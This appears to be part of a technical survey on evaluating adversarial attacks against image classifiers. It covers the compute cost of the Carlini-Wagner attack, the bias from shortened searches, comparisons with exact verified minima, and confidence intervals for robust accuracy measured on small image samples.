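Comparing attacks by iteration count alone can mislead when their designs differ. Cinà and colleagues note that an iteration may be a single forward and backward pass in one attack, but include restarts or an internal search for settings in another. Their AttackBench software wraps the model in an object that counts every forward or backward pass as a query and stops the attack when the query budget runs out. Each gradient takes two passes, so 90,000 gradients are 180,000 queries. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes as queries, so their budget of 1,000 queries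 corresponds to about 2,000 in AttackBench.

Tuning can multiply the computation again. Pintor and colleagues tried four starting values of c and four learning rates for the Carlini-Wagner attack. In one comparison, they chose the best combination separately for each image, which took 16 complete runs per image. Although they had cut each run to 9 search steps of 250 iterations, the 16 runs still come to 36,000 gradients per image.

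### Running times in 2018

The most useful timings of the full schedule date from 2018. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the untargeted L2 attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, using one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 11 GB of memory. Their version ends a search step early when progress stalls, so it used between 24% and 60% of the 90,000 gradients allowed. They compared it with their own attack, DDN, which adjusts the size of the perturbation directly, so it doesn't need to search for c.

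In the table, the last two columns are the running time divided by the number of images and the number of gradients. The DDN column uses its 1,000-gradient setting.

| Dataset | Gradients per image, Carlini-Wagner | Time for 1,000 images | Time per gradient, Carlini-Wagner | Time per gradient, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 857 s (14 minutes) | 0.016 ms | 0.015 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 1,793 s (30 minutes) | 0.050 ms | 0.048 ms |
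| ImageNet | 21,309 | 127,756 s (35.5 hours) | 6.0 ms | 5.9 ms |

On ImageNet, a gradient took about 6 milliseconds in both the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN. The Carlini-Wagner attack was slower because it computed 21 times as many gradients at this setting; its other operations added almost no time. Attacks took longest on ImageNet, despite needing the fewest gradients, because a gradient of the Inception v3 network took 120 times as long as one of the small CIFAR-10 network, as the last two columns show.

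The gradient counts are averages over batches, not images. All 1,000 MNIST images ran in a single batch, so 54,007 appears to be the count for that one run, including iterations that many images no longer needed. The ImageNet images ran in 20 batches of 50. Smaller batches may stop sooner, so the lower count on ImageNet is only weak evidence that its images are easier to search.

Simple arithmetic extends these timings to full test sets, if the remaining images behave like the first 1,000:

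- The 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 74 days on the same card. Skipping the 22.5% that Inception v3 misclassifies without any attack would reduce this to about 57 days.
- The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 5 hours, and the 10,000 MNIST test images about 2.4 hours.
- A search towards all nine wrong classes would raise those two figures to about 45 and 21 hours, if each targeted search took as long as the untargeted one.
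- A 20-step attack on the 50,000 ImageNet images would take about 100 minutes for each ε.

A cap of 1,000 samples was thus nearly necessary on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it saved a few hours in an untargeted evaluation of these small networks. A cap on CIFAR-10 is easier to justify for the much larger networks common in robust training, because each gradient takes more compute.

Later timings confirm that the time per gradient does not explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack is slow. Pintor and colleagues timed several attacks in 2021 on a newer card, an RTX 2080 Ti. On three robust CIFAR-10 models, the Carlini-Wagner attack took 26 to 31 milliseconds per query, 6% to 7% longer than DDN. On MNIST models, it took 17% to 23% longer. An attack called FAB took 84 milliseconds per query on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 26 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, because FAB computes a gradient for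 every class.

The newer card's speed advantage can't be worked out from these figures. On the small MNIST network that both groups attacked, Pintor and colleagues report 4.2 milliseconds per query, about 270 times the per-query time implied by the 2018 measurements. The gap is probably due to batching, since a graphics card can process hundreds of small images in little more time than one, and the 2018 figure divides the time among 1,000 images. In any case, a faster card would speed up both kinds of attack. On a card ten times as fast, the ImageNet run would still take a week, compared with ten minutes for the 20-step attack.

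### Carlini and Wagner on running time

Carlini and Wagner did not report exact running times because they thought an unfair comparison was worse than none. The times would partly have reflected how much work had gone into each program. They had written their L2 attack to run hundreds of searches at once on a graphics card, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but had not done the same for their L0 and L∞ attacks. Among the older attacks, their code ran fast gradient sign in parallel but not JSMA.

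Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. That factor of 10 is small next to a ratio of 4,500, but the time for iterative gradient sign includes the search for the smallest ε that worked, which required repeated runs on each image.

No attack took longer than a few minutes on any one image, which Carlini and Wagner call fast enough for an adversary. The ImageNet measurement of about two minutes per image is consistent with that. But an evaluator needs a result for every image in the sample, whereas an adversary may need only one altered image.

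Speed also matters for adversarial training, where the attack has to run again each time an image comes up. At the 2018 speed, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 14 hours, and Rony and colleagues trained their MNIST model for 50 passes. Mądry and colleagues used 40 gradients per image when training on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10.

### Why every image needs its own c

The fixed-step problem is easier because it constrains only the perturbation. If a step makes the perturbation too large, the attack shrinks it. The minimum-perturbation problem constrains the network's classification, and no simple projection moves an image to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore uses the penalty c·f, and the right weight c differs from image to image.

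A general form of the earlier linear example shows what the right weight depends on. If the gap at the original image is g and its gradient has length L, the objective d² + c(g − Ld) is lowest at d = cL/2. The boundary lies at d = g/L, so the smallest c that works is

*c = 2g/L².*

With g = 1 and L = 2, this gives the 0.5 of the earlier example. An image with g = 10 and L = 20 has the same minimal distance, 0.5, but its smallest workable c is 0.05. An image with g = 10 and L = 2 has a minimal distance of 5 and needs c = 5. For a linear classifier, an attack could calculate c in advance. In a deep network, L changes between the original image and the boundary, so its value at the original image is only a rough guide to c.

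In practice, the best c that Rony and colleagues found in nine search steps for each MNIST image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained models often needed a higher c than ordinary ones. The formula suggests why. It can also be written as c = 2d/L, where d is the minimal distance, so c rises when the nearest error is further away or the gradient is smaller.

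Covering this range uses up much of the search schedule. If the search starts from c = 0.01, as in the 2018 measurements, the attack on an image that needs c = 32 fails at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and succeeds at 100, leaving four of the nine steps to narrow the interval between 10 and 100. For an image at the other end of the range, the attack succeeds immediately, and the search must then halve c five times to bring it below 0.0005. In both cases, each step may take the full 10,000 iterations because the public code restarts from the original image every time.

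### Why each search step is slow

Rony and colleagues note that penalty methods generally converge slowly. One reason can be seen in the linear example with the boundary at 0.5, where plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 closes 2% of the remaining distance to d = c at each iteration.

| c | Iterations until the descent crosses the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35 |
| 0.508 | 206 |
| 0.501 | 308 |
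| 0.499 | never |

The attack searches for the smallest c that works, and descent is slowest near that value. Just above it, the gradient of the loss term barely exceeds that of the distance term when the image reaches the boundary. An attack stopped after 300 iterations would record a failure at both c = 0.501 and c = 0.499, although the first would have succeeded eight iterations later. Adam rescales its steps, so small gradients slow it less, but it also needs enough iterations to distinguish a slow success from a failure.

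The descent also loses time at the boundary, crossing back and forth by a distance that depends on the step size. Smaller steps locate the boundary more precisely but take longer to reach it. If the boundary is curved, the descent must also move along it to the closest point while crossing back and forth, and only the distance term moves it in that direction.

### What the extra gradients buy

One Carlini-Wagner run gives the whole robustness curve, while a fixed-step attack has to run again for each ε. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD at a series of ε values and found that the accuracy of their MNIST model fell sharply just beyond 0.3, the value used in training. A single test at 0.3 would not have shown the drop.

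The curve alone doesn't justify the extra computation, however. Computing 20 points with a 20-step attack takes 400 gradients per image, while one default Carlini-Wagner run uses enough gradients for 4,500 points. An evaluator could save more by skipping images at larger limits once the attack has found an error at a smaller one. If the goal is a distance for each image, a binary search over ε needs only 200 gradients, since ten runs of 20 steps narrow the distance to about a thousandth of the starting range.

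The stronger argument for the longer search is that it may find errors that a fixed-step attack misses. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model against L∞ changes and reported quite good accuracy under L2-bounded PGD, even at ε = 4.5. Rony and colleagues ran the full Carlini-Wagner schedule on the public version of the model and got a median L2 distance of 2.11, so half the images could be misclassified with changes less than half that limit. Robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so most of the apparent robustness at 4.5 was attack bias. DDN revealed the same problem with 1,000 gradients per image instead of Carlini-Wagner's 90,000, and reached a lower median of 1.90.

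## 2017–2026: what a shortened search does to the result

An evaluator who can't compute 90,000 gradients per image can run fewer iterations, fix c instead of searching for it, or do both. The attack usually still finds an error on nearly every image, so a high success rate is not evidence that the distances are right. How far off they are depends on the dataset and the network. On some networks, even the full schedule misses many closer errors.

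### Searches with 100 gradients

Rony and colleagues also ran the untargeted L2 attack with at most 100 gradients per image, using either four values of c with 25 iterations each or a single fixed c with 100 iterations. They tuned both schedules for each dataset, trying five learning rates and seven starting values of c. The table gives the average L2 distance over successful attacks on 1,000 images.

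| | 4 values of c × 25 | 1 value of c × 100 | Full schedule, 9 × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.74 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.154 |
| ImageNet | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the short searches gave distances 12% to 25% longer than the full search did. On ImageNet, the distances were 2.1 and 3.4 times as long.

The Adam optimiser probably explains part of the ImageNet result. Adam's first step moves every variable by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. At the lowest rate that Rony and colleagues tried, 0.01, this shifts a mid-grey pixel by about 0.005. Inception v3 takes 268,203 pixel values, so the first step alone can have an L2 length of about 2.6, several times the distance to the nearest misclassified image. The search has time to recover from this in 10,000 iterations, but very little in 25. The tuning may also have made the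 result worse, because Rony and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for targeted attacks, while the table shows untargeted ones. Targeted attacks have further to go and so tend to need a larger c.

An attack can find small perturbations with only 100 gradients per image. In the paper that introduced the DDN attack, DDN's perturbations on ImageNet had an average L2 norm of 0.38 with this budget. That was smaller than the average from the full Carlini-Wagner search, though DDN failed on 0.4% of the images.

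A shortened search, like any weakness in an attack, makes the model look more robust than it is. On MNIST, the median distance was 1.74 with four values of c and 1.64 with one. Both medians exceed 1.5, so at least half of the images would have counted as robust at ε = 1.5 under either short search, compared with 42.1% under the full search.

The average distance can hide this when an attack fails often, because it leaves out the images on which the attack failed. In the targeted tests on MNIST, the search with a fixed c reached the hardest class for only 31.7% of the images, and its average distance on those was 2.61, 3% above the full schedule's 2.54. Splitting the 100 iterations over four values of c raised the success rate to 69.9% but also raised the average distance to 5.01, so the fixed-c search looks better on average distance alone.

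### Binarized networks at 100 and 1,000 iterations

A short search can also make a defence appear to work. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) tested networks in which most weights and internal signals are either +1 or −1. They ran the targeted L2 attack on the MNIST test set towards all nine wrong classes, a total of 90,000 attacks per network.

Galloway and colleagues attacked binarized networks with 256 filters in the first layer. After 100 iterations, the network trained without adversarial examples still classified 22% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 29% for the adversarially trained one. They saw a considerable benefit from adversarial training between 10 and 100 iterations, but at 1,000 iterations both networks were at 19%, plus or minus 3 points. Stopping at 100 iterations would have shown a gain that came from the attack's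 slower progress on the adversarially trained network.

They also tested a network that draws the weights of one layer at random on every forward pass, so each iteration of the attack runs against a slightly different network. The network's accuracy under attack fell from 71% at 100 iterations to 38% at 1,000, but the paper's conclusion still gives the 71% figure.

Even the accuracy figures at 1,000 iterations are hard to interpret as robustness, because the attack had no perturbation limit. In their 2019 evaluation guide, Carlini and colleagues note that an attack without a limit should eventually succeed on every image, since it can turn the image into one of another class. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of another class is below 9. An accuracy of 19% or 38% under an unlimited attack therefore measures how often the search failed. The guide recommends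 reporting the average or median perturbation distance instead.

For the binarized networks, though, the distances would have been misleading too. At 100 iterations, adversarial training raised the 256-filter network's accuracy but cut its average distance from 3.2 to 2.4. The random network with 71% accuracy had the shortest average distance, 1.9. Galloway and colleagues do not say how they treated failed attacks in these averages. Leaving them out or counting them as zero would tend to make the averages too short. A robustness curve that counts each failure as a very distant error would avoid the contradiction between accuracy and distance, but it would still overestimate robustness.

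Running the attack for 1,000 iterations took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, which helps explain why Galloway and colleagues used 100 iterations for their main table.

### Doubling the iterations

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original number was too small. They also suggest plotting success against iterations for at least a few inputs to see whether the curve levels off. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a limit of 8/255, they expect it to level off within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they cite one defence that took a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

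To check whether a minimum-perturbation attack has run for enough iterations, evaluators have to compare distances, or robust accuracy at a stated ε. On ImageNet, the schedule with four values of c succeeded on 100% of the images, so doubling the iterations could not have raised its success rate, yet its distances averaged 3.4 times those of the full search.

The check can also pass when the attack has not converged. In the earlier linear example, plain gradient descent with c fixed at 0.508 needs 206 iterations to cross the boundary at 0.5. An evaluator who tries 100 iterations and then 200 sees no success either time and wrongly concludes that the attack has converged. The attack would have succeeded at 400 iterations, so doubling several times is safer than doubling once.

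More iterations do not help if c is too small or if the descent has settled in a poor local minimum. In the example with two wrong classes at distances 1 and 0.4, the untargeted search returns a distance of 1 however long it runs. Random starting points address the second problem. The 2019 guide says they can shorten the distances by 10% and suggests using at least ten.

### Distances checked against exact minima

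Comparing two schedules shows only which is worse. Measuring how far the longer one is from the true minimum requires computing that minimum, which is possible only for small networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for a tiny MNIST network using a verifier called Reluplex, in a paper originally titled *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*.

They started from the distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack had found and used Reluplex to check for errors within half that distance. If Reluplex proved there were none, they raised the lower bound, and if it found one, they reduced the upper bound. They repeated this until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other, which takes about six rounds from a distance of 0.042. Some runs timed out.

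The network had three layers of 24 neurons and classified 97% of the test images correctly. A second copy had adversarial training. Ten images, each paired with nine wrong classes, gave 90 cases for each copy and norm. The L1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Attack's average distance | Exact average | Average reduction per case |
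|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The usual summary, that exact minima are about 12% closer, comes from the two L∞ rows. Six finished cases are too few to support a conclusion about L1 on the ordinary network. The comparison also omits L2, the norm most evaluators use with the attack.

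When the attack did badly on one wrong class, it often did badly on others for the same image. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact minima were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's results. In the worst cases, the descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example. When Carlini, Katz and colleagues began by moving the image a small step in the right direction, the descent reached the true minimum much more often, which is another argument for random starting points.

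This kind of bias does little harm to a comparison if it affects both models equally. In the 35 L∞ cases where the verifier finished on both networks, adversarial training increased the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so an evaluator using only the attack would have reached nearly the same conclusion about the defence.

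Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. They trained nine small networks per dataset, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and computed exact L∞ distances with the solver MIPVerify. Exploratory runs were limited to 120 seconds, and if these did not prove a minimum, a main run had up to 7,200 seconds. The computation took about 45,000 core-hours, and they still had to drop 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results because the solver had not proven a minimum.

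Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks, one of which only added random noise, with two groups of settings, one thorough and one quicker. The table shows how much the average distance exceeded the exact one.

| Attack | MNIST, thorough | MNIST, quick | CIFAR-10, thorough | CIFAR-10, quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| PGD, with a search over ε | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
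| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Closest result of all seven | 4.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The quick Carlini-Wagner setting allowed up to 100 iterations, and the thorough one allowed up to 1,000 on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, switching to the thorough setting removed less than a quarter of the overestimate. The extra iterations may not account for all of that reduction, since the thorough setting also lowered the threshold τ in smaller steps.

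More computation did not always make the distance estimates more accurate. The thorough settings also used smaller learning rates for some attacks. The Brendel and Bethge attack, one of the seven, overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by 51% with its quick settings and by 509% with its thorough ones, which used 25 times as many iterations and a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

Taking the closest result from several attacks worked far better than lengthening any one of them. With the thorough settings, DeepFool was the best of the three single attacks on CIFAR-10 and the worst on MNIST, so an evaluator could not have picked the best one in advance. Leaving out the Carlini-Wagner attack raised the overestimate on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 3.8% under the same settings. These networks are tiny and classified only 32% to 56% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the overestimates may not carry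 over to the networks that people use.

Computing the exact minimum perturbation is unlikely to become routine for large networks. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a network misclassifies any input within a given distance of the original is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), so no known algorithm is fast on every such network.

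### The full search against three attacks combined

For larger networks, the best available check is whether another attack finds a closer adversarial example. Rony and colleagues ran the full Carlini-Wagner schedule, DDN with 1,000 gradients, and DeepFool on the same images, then kept the smallest perturbation for each image. The table gives the resulting robust accuracy.

| Model | ε (L2) | Carlini-Wagner, full | DDN | DeepFool | All three |
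|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.5 | 42.1% | 45.2% | 81.8% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' model | 1.5 | 73.0% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 1.5 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model | 0.5 | 57.1% | 56.9% | 64.7% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 0.5 | 67.9% | 68.0% | 69.9% | 67.6% |

In four of the five rows, the full search is within 1.3 percentage points of the combined result. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, its estimate of robustness is 5.7 points too high, because it counted 57 of every 1,000 images as robust although an attack that takes less compute had found an error within the limit. The average distance on that model was 2.08 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.69 for the three attacks combined.

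This bias distorts a comparison between models, unlike the bias on the tiny verified network. On MNIST, the DDN-trained model leads Mądry and colleagues' model by 15 points under the full Carlini-Wagner search and by almost 20 points under the three attacks together.

On the same model, DDN also missed errors that one of the other two attacks found, on 2.6% of the images. Even the combined 67.3% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

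### Default settings in software

Many evaluators run the attack with their software's default settings, which vary widely. Perceptron, a package for testing robustness (Baidu, 2019), uses five search steps of 1,000 iterations each.

| Software | Values of c | Iterations per value | Most gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's L2 code | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Baidu's Perceptron | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
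| torchattacks | 1 (fixed at c = 1) | 50 | 50 |

The largest budget is 1,800 times the smallest. According to comments in Baidu's code, too few iterations "will produce poor results", and the starting value of c matters unless there are many search steps.

Perceptron's search has only five steps. It starts at c = 0.01 and multiplies c by ten after each failure, so it can reach at most c = 100. In Rony and colleagues' measurements, the largest c that any MNIST image required was 32. For such an image, the attack fails four times and succeeds on the last step at c = 100, about three times the necessary value, with no steps left to reduce it. For an image that needs c = 200, the attack returns no adversarial example.

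With c fixed at 1, the attack should fail on every image that needs a larger value. In the linear case, an image that needs c = 32 stays on the correct side of the boundary however many iterations the evaluator allows, so the evaluator would have to try a larger c to detect the problem, because the doubling test would miss it.

### What "CW" can refer to

The label "CW" in a results table doesn't show which of these searches the evaluator ran, or even which norm it minimised. Galloway and colleagues used the label for a targeted L2 attack with 100 iterations. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used it for L1 and L∞ versions, and Marro and Lombardi wrote their own L∞ version, which stops raising c at 20. Mądry and colleagues used the label in their tables for a fixed-step attack.

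Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack avoids the gradient of the norm, but Baidu's L∞ version uses it. Baidu's code always sets the gradient's sign to +1, whether the attack has brightened or darkened the pixel. If the pixel has been darkened, a descent step on the norm darkens it further, which increases the distance the step is meant to reduce.

If a paper reports "CW" with a step size and an ε that limits the perturbation, the attack is almost certainly a fixed-step one, and its result can't be read as a distance. If the paper reports a list of distances, the reader also needs to know the norm, how many values of c were tried, the number of iterations for each, and the success rate. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to publish all such settings, above all the number of iterations.

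## Testing on 1,000 images or fewer, and the error in robust accuracy

Evaluators can also save computation by attacking fewer images. Each search stays as thorough as before, but the result contains sampling error. If the images are a random sample, a short formula gives the likely size of that error. However, evaluators often don't choose their images at random.

### From 1,000 images to 100

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each dataset without explaining why, and later evaluations, including the one by Rony and colleagues, used the same number. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) still used 1,000 ImageNet images, although its attacks took only 100 steps. The checklist in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues has no item on the number of test images or on confidence intervals.

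In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) proposed cascade adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images made for another network that has already had adversarial training. They ran an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on only 100 test images, ten from each class, because the attack is "computationally expensive".

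For each CIFAR-10 image, Na and colleagues combined seven values of c with 25 values of the threshold τ and allowed 2,000 iterations for each pair, for a total of 350,000 gradients per image. That is almost four times the 90,000 of Carlini's default L2 schedule. The iterative gradient sign attack in the same results table takes five gradients per image at ε = 4/255, and they ran it on the test set.

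The table below gives their results for four CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. The pivot loss is an extra training term that pulls the network's internal representation of an altered image towards that of the original.

| Training | Accuracy under iterative gradient sign | Images out of 100 that survived Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 59.4% | 25 |
| The same, plus cascade training | 69.3% | 20 |
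| One-step training with pivot loss | 64.1% | 32 |
| The same, plus cascade training | 73.5% | 27 |

In both pairs of networks, cascade training raised accuracy under the faster attack by nine or ten points, but the slower attack failed on five fewer images. Whether a difference of five images out of 100 is meaningful depends on the sampling error.

### The standard error

Let p be the share of all images that the classifier still gets right under the attack. Score each tested image 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. A random image scores 1 with probability p, so its score differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference is

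*p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).*

Averaging the scores of n independent images divides this by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and p:

*standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).*

In about 95% of samples, the measured share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, so a range extending that far on either side of the measured share contains p in about 95% of samples. This range is called a 95% confidence interval. The standard error depends on p, which is unknown, so the simplest version of the interval estimates it from the measured share.

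| Images | Standard error at p = 50% | 95% margin at p = 50% | 95% margin at p = 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. If two evaluators run the same attack on the same model with separate random samples of 1,000 images, their results can differ by 4 points when robust accuracy is near 50%.

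These margins are large compared with the gap between the full Carlini-Wagner search and three attacks combined, which was at most 1.3 points on four of Rony and colleagues' five models. For models like those four, an evaluator with 1,000 images would usually make the estimate more accurate by adding images than by running a longer search.

Taking equal numbers from each class, as Na and colleagues did, makes the error slightly smaller, because the mix of classes no longer varies by chance. The formula then uses the average of p(1 − p) across the classes. Suppose robust accuracy is 30% in five classes and 70% in the other five. Overall robust accuracy is 50%, which gives a p(1 − p) of 0.25, but the average across the classes is 0.21, so the margin for 1,000 images falls from 3.1 points to 2.8.

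### Small samples and results near 0% or 100%

The simple interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, fails when almost every image survives or almost none does. If none of 100 images survives, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If one survives, its lower end is below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, advises against this kind of approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.)

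The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the measured share. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured share p̂. Its two ends solve

*(p̂ − p)² = z²·p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96,*

which is a quadratic equation in p with the solutions

*p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).*

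The midpoint of the Wilson interval is roughly the share of surviving images you would get after adding two survivors and two failures to the sample. With 5 survivors out of 100, the midpoint is about 6.7% instead of 5%. This shift towards 50% shrinks as n grows, and the Wilson interval approaches the simple one.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. With 5 survivors out of 100, its upper end is the value of p at which 5 or fewer survivors would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the value at which 5 or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

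| Survivors out of 100 | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time for every p, but it is often wider than it needs to be. Voráček (2024) explains why in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. A test on n images has only n + 1 possible outcomes, and so n + 1 possible intervals, whose coverage cannot be exactly 95% for every p. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average but sometimes falls below it. Either interval is suitable for robust accuracy, because *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) cites a 1993 recommendation by Vollset that includes both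 among the intervals that are safe at all times. At 500 survivors out of 1,000, all three intervals agree to within 0.1 percentage points.

An attack that succeeds on 100 of 100 images therefore does not prove that robust accuracy is zero. If robust accuracy is p, the attack succeeds on each random image with probability at most 1 − p, and on all 100 with probability at most (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3% this bound is 4.8%, or about one sample in 21. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ to 5% gives an upper limit of 2.95% on p. The limit in the table is higher, at 3.6%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side. If the attack succeeds on all n images, the one-sided limit is approximately 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 images.

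An ordinary network tested by Na and colleagues classified none of 100 MNIST images correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack at ε = 0.3. That result alone would allow a robust accuracy of up to 3%. But the network's accuracy on the test set was 0.0% under iterative gradient sign, which takes less computation. That attack had already shown that almost none of the test images were robust, so the Carlini-Wagner attack added nothing.

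### The test set or future images

The formula so far treats the tested images as draws from an endless supply. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, and an evaluator who attacks 1,000 of them has already settled the result for a tenth of the set. If the aim is to estimate the result on that test set, the standard error shrinks by the finite-population correction

*√((N − n)/(N − 1)),*

where N is the size of the test set. For 1,000 of 10,000 images, the factor is 0.949, so the margin at p = 50% falls from 3.1 to 2.9 points. For 5,000 images, the factor is 0.707 and the margin falls from 1.4 to 1.0. When the evaluator attacks all 10,000, the factor is zero. For 1,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images it is 0.99, which hardly matters.

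The correction is right for comparing a result from a subset with a published figure for the whole test set, but not for estimating how the classifier will do on new images of the same kind. The test set is itself a sample of such images, so attacking all of it still leaves a margin of 1.0 point at p = 50%. The squares of the two margins add, so 2.9 points between subset and test set and 1.0 point between test set and new images give √(2.94² + 0.98²) = 3.1 points, which is the uncorrected margin.

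Proofs of robustness have the same limitation. Carlini and colleagues point out that a certified result applies only to the specific examples it covers. A proof for every test image would remove the attack bias on the test set, but not the sampling error for new images.

### Two models on the same images

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is more robust. Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 60% and model B has 57% on the same 1,000 images, which divide as follows.

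| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 52% | 8% |
| A fails | 5% | 35% |

If the two results came from separate samples, their squared standard errors would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.57 × 0.43/1,000), or 2.2 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would then run from −1.3 to 7.3 points, so either model could be better.

But the models faced the same images, and the 87% on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. Score each image +1 if only A survives, −1 if only B survives and 0 otherwise. With u and v for the shares of +1 and −1, the average score is u − v and its standard error is

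*√((u + v − (u − v)²)/n).*

With u = 0.08 and v = 0.05, this gives an error of 1.1 points, half the error without pairing, and requires no extra attacks. The interval now runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points, so A is probably better.

With 100 images, the paired standard error is 3.6 points and the interval runs from −4 to +10. On eight images only A withstands the attack, and on five only B does. If the models were equally robust, each of these 13 images would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would happen 58% of the time. With this much disagreement between the models, an evaluator needs about 1,100 images for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

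The paired calculation requires the result for each image or the counts of disagreements. Na and colleagues give only totals, but these still allow some conclusions about the first pair of networks in their table, if both networks faced the same 100 images and those were in effect a random sample. The evidence that cascade training did harm is strongest if the 20 images on which the cascade-trained network withstood the attack were all among the 25 on which the other network did. The networks would then differ on five images, all in the other network's favour, and five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. Any other overlap makes the evidence weaker, so the 100 images can't show that cascade training reduced robustness.

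However, they are evidence against the ten-point gain measured with the attack that needs less compute. The paired interval for the change under Carlini-Wagner is widest if no image survived on both networks. Even then, it runs from −18 to +8 points, which excludes a gain of 9.9.

Pairing helps just as much when an evaluator compares two attacks on one model. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, the full Carlini-Wagner search and three attacks combined give accuracies 5.7 points apart, with a paired margin of ±1.4 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a margin of ±4.0 points. An evaluator can therefore detect a modest attack bias with 1,000 images, even though each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points.

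Shirian and colleagues calculate paired intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the tested images, with repeats allowed, and records how much the difference varies. Both results for an image stay together. Using 2,000 such samples from 4,750 images, they estimated that one way of limiting pixel changes made an attack succeed 45.5 percentage points more often than another, with an interval from 44.1 to 46.9. Pairing narrowed the interval only slightly because the two methods gave different outcomes on almost half of the images.

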